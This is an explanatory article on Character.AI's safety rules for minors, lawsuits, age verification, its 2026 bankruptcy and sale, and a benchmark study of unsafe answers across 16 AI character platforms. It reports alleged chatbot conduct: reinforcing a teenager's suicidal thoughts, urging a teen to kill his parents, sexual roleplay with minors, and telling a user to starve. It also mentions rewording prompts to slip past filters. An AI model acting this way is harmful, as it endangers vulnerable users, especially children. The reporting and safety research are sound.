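In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). She also claimed that the company knew or "should have known" that its product would harm minors, as Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports.

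Two Texas families sued that December. The News International reported their allegations that the site exposed their children to sexually explicit content and encouraged self-harm. In one conversation, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a teenager to kill his parents for limiting his screen time.

Character.AI already had a content filter when these conversations took place. The filter annoyed adults by interrupting their stories, but if the allegations are true, it failed to block sexual conversations with children.

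The company responded by adding stricter filters and building a separate model for users under 18, which it meant to steer away from "sensitive or suggestive content". In an April 2025 assessment, Common Sense Media, an organisation that rates media for families, found that teenagers could still easily reach explicit sexual roleplay, especially in voice mode, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use the site.

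Kentucky's attorney general also sued. A less redacted version of the complaint became public in October 2026. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) described conversations from 2025 in which a chatbot allegedly called a user a "whale" and told them to starve. Oberoi could not get the chatbots to repeat this behaviour. This failure is weak evidence against the allegation, because the company had since added safeguards and one reporter can try only a few conversations.

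### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, Fortune (2025) reported. About 10% of the site's 20 million users were under 18, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Character.AI said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Until then, the company had treated the danger to minors mainly as one of bad replies, which a better filter could catch. But a filter can't do much about a teenager who talks to a character for hours every night, since each message may be harmless.

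eSafety also gives 25 November 2025 as the date the limit took effect. Minors kept some other features, including Stories, a more structured kind of fiction. There is no sign that the company later loosened the limit, and state attorneys general still described its restrictions on minors as current in October 2026.

The limit works only if the site can recognise minors. While Character.AI was preparing the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, noted that users entered their own date of birth and could easily give a false one. Character.AI then combined its own methods of estimating age with tools from Persona, an identity-checking company, according to The Record. A user first takes a selfie, and Persona asks for an identity document only if the selfie check fails. Character.AI says it never sees the document.

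On 25 November, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that this check was so far available only to some users in the United States. Some adults never saw a prompt, probably because the system had already judged them adults from their account activity. The site had wrongly classified other adults as minors and gave them no way to prove their age with a document. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported early doubts about the age check.

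Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that the states later counted 2.1 million American accounts whose users had declared an age under 18. That figure excludes teenagers who had lied about their age.

### The rules in late 2026

ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' policies, saved a copy of Character.AI's community guidelines in May 2026 and found the same text on 21 October. It has since withdrawn its quotations of the guidelines, so the exact wording is less certain than the general content.

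The guidelines ban pornography and nudity for everyone, as well as grooming and any sexual exploitation of children. They also ban harassment, hateful content, encouraging self-harm or eating disorders, and helping with crimes. The rule on violence covers real-world violence, torture and gore, so a baron may be allowed to threaten a fictional miller, but a torture scene is not allowed. Users may not ask characters for medical or legal advice, which is strange because a character called Psychologist had received millions of messages on the site.

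The rules separately prohibit trying to get around the safety systems, so someone who rewords a harmless scene until it passes the filter could be breaking them. Character.AI can remove content, warn users, suspend or permanently ban them, and report serious cases to the police. ConductAtlas found no appeal procedure in the guidelines.

ConductAtlas' *Age Restrictions (13/16 Minimum)* lists the minimum age as 13, or 16 in Europe and the United Kingdom. The guidelines still described a special chat model for under-18s, with stricter filters and fewer characters, almost a year after minors had lost open-ended chat. Either this model runs the features that minors kept, or the company had not updated the text.

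A new owner may soon control these rules. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The company faced lawsuits and had also struggled to earn enough money, as Dupré (2026) noted in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

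Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.AI with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards. It will receive adults' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. The announcement leaves open whether minors will be able to sign up again under the new owner. The court scheduled the sale hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

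### The two services side by side

The table compares Character.AI's rules as of early December 2026 with what is known about pygmalion.chat. "Unknown" does not mean that PygmalionAI has no rule.

| | Character.AI | pygmalion.chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Bans pornography and nudity, including for adults | Advertised "unrestricted" models in June 2025; content rules unknown |
| Minimum age | 13, or 16 in Europe and the UK | Unknown |
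| Limits for under-18s | No open-ended chat since 25 November 2025 | Unknown |
| Age check | Declared birth date and account activity; selfie, then identity document, at first only in the US | Unknown |
| Who decides | The company, and its new owner if the sale goes through | PygmalionAI, as the operator |
| Penalties | Removal of content, warnings, suspension, permanent ban, report to the police | Unknown |

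Character.AI and PygmalionAI can each change their own website's rules or sell the site to someone who will. The larger difference is that PygmalionAI's users have already downloaded its models, and no later owner can add a filter or an age check to those copies.

### What a test of 16 platforms found

Written rules don't show how characters behave. The best evidence of their behavior is *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, a study by Wei, Zhang and Tyson presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. They tested 16 popular platforms, including Character.AI but not pygmalion.chat.

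On each platform, the researchers chose the 100 most popular characters and 100 others at random from the default listing. They took 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a public test that covers 16 kinds of harm, such as fraud, hate and dangerous information, and picked the versions that models find hardest to answer safely. Each character received 50 questions, each in a new chat, so each group of 100 characters went through the full set once, for a total of 10,000 questions per platform. An automated judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 and above as unsafe. They compared the judge's ratings with people's ratings and found the judge reliable.

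The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of questions on average. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7%. Those models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the 17.7% figure does not cover the newest ones.

Character.AI had the third-lowest rate of the 16 platforms, though its rate was higher than that of every general-purpose model. SpicyChat, which had sponsored the training of Pygmalion-2, had the fourth-highest. This isn't reliable evidence about PygmalionAI's models, because the study doesn't identify the model behind SpicyChat's characters.

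Critics of filtering can point to the finding that, on average across platforms, characters that were not supposed to produce adult content did so in answer to 46% of the relevant questions. Filters on such platforms may therefore interrupt users without protecting them much. Character.AI's own rate may have been lower than the average.

Supporters of filtering can cite a comparison of characters on nine platforms that label some as NSFW. The NSFW characters gave more unsafe answers than the others on all nine, even though the researchers did not count their adult content as unsafe, and the difference was statistically significant on five. Wei and colleagues suggest that adapting a model or its instructions for sexual content may weaken its other safeguards. If so, PygmalionAI's training against refusals could have made its models more willing to help with fraud as well as to play villains.

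But the researchers compared characters that already existed, and people who write sexual characters may also write crueller ones. LoveScape also fits this explanation poorly, because it had the lowest rate of unsafe answers even though it was one of the nine platforms that allowed NSFW characters.

The study is also relevant to PygmalionAI's complaint about refusals. Fewer than a tenth of Character.AI's safe answers were refusals, so its characters mostly avoided harm in some other way, perhaps by changing the subject. A roleplay model can apparently be safer than most of its competitors without often refusing to answer. The study did not test whether such a model can also play a convincing villain.

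Wei and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe speech can belong in fiction, and that a world of inoffensive characters "would lack depth". Their judge could count a murderer's threat as a failure even if it was right for the story. They also recognise that single questions cannot capture what happens over a long conversation, which is a serious limitation here because the lawsuits describe relationships that developed over many chats. The averages may also understate how much unsafe content most users encounter, since on half the platforms, including Character.AI, popular characters were significantly less safe than randomly chosen ones.

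### An age check or a filter?

An adult who wants to write a sexual or violent story can accept an age check, which controls who can use a service, and still object to a filter on what it will show them.

By the end of 2025, Character.AI could identify at least some of its adult users, which made an NSFW toggle for them more practical, but the company kept its ban on pornography for everyone. Protecting minors is still part of the case for the ban, because a sixteen-year-old who passes the selfie check gets the adult version. As the check improves, though, the company has to rely more on its other reason from 2023, that sexual chat would change who came to the site, which is a legitimate business concern but has little to do with child safety.

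For PygmalionAI, offering unrestricted models to adults is easy to defend on a site that reliably keeps children out and much harder on one that asks only for an email address. A stricter check would ask people to show their faces or documents, and many adults would reasonably hesitate to do that on a site where they may be writing things they would never want linked to their names.

Protecting an adult whom a chatbot tells to starve would take a narrower rule against encouraging users to harm themselves, because neither an age check nor a filter for sexual content would help. Such a rule would restrict fiction very little, since a baron in a story could still threaten a miller. It would be hard to apply in roleplay, though, because the user is often playing the miller, and a model or a moderator has to work out whether the baron is talking to the character or the user.
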